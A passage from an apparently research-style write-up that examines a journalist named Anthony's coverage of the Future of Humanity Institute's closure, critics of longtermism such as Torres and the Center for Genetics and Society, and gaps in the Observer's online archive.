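These readers all belonged to the movement being criticized or followed it closely, so it is not surprising that they found the article hostile. Their complaints suggest that it discussed Bankman-Fried and probably the email. They rarely mention a particular passage, so it is hard to tell whether they objected to errors, the tone or simply the choice of subject.

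The Center for Genetics and Society, which had criticised Bostrom since at least 2006 for supporting genetic enhancement, called the institute's closure good news for the future of humanity. Its post, *End of the Future of Humanity*, described effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism as "pernicious ideologies". The post also recommends a Guardian "obituary" of the institute for uncovering some unflattering details. That obituary is probably an earlier report than Anthony's, because the post says Oxford closed the institute "last week".

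### Other articles by Anthony

Anthony had already written about Torres, the institute's best-known opponent, in an Observer article of 22 July 2023, *'What if everybody decided not to have children?' The philosopher questioning humanity's future*. Second-hand sources give only a few details of it. Torres had just published a history of ideas about human extinction. They do not want extinction to happen, but the article reports their view that it would not be bad in itself if it came about without violence, for instance through falling birth rates.

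Anthony called Torres longtermism's "most vehement critic". Out of context, the phrase could be a compliment or a caution, but it shows that he had encountered the case against longtermism at least nine months before he wrote about the institute.

No later article by him about AI has come to light. The recent pieces on his New Zealand Listener page are about other subjects. The Observer's website is weak evidence either way, because the paper's new owner, Tortoise Media, built the site from scratch. In *Catching up…*, the Observer columnist John Naughton reported that his own columns, including one about AI, had accidentally disappeared from the online edition during the move.
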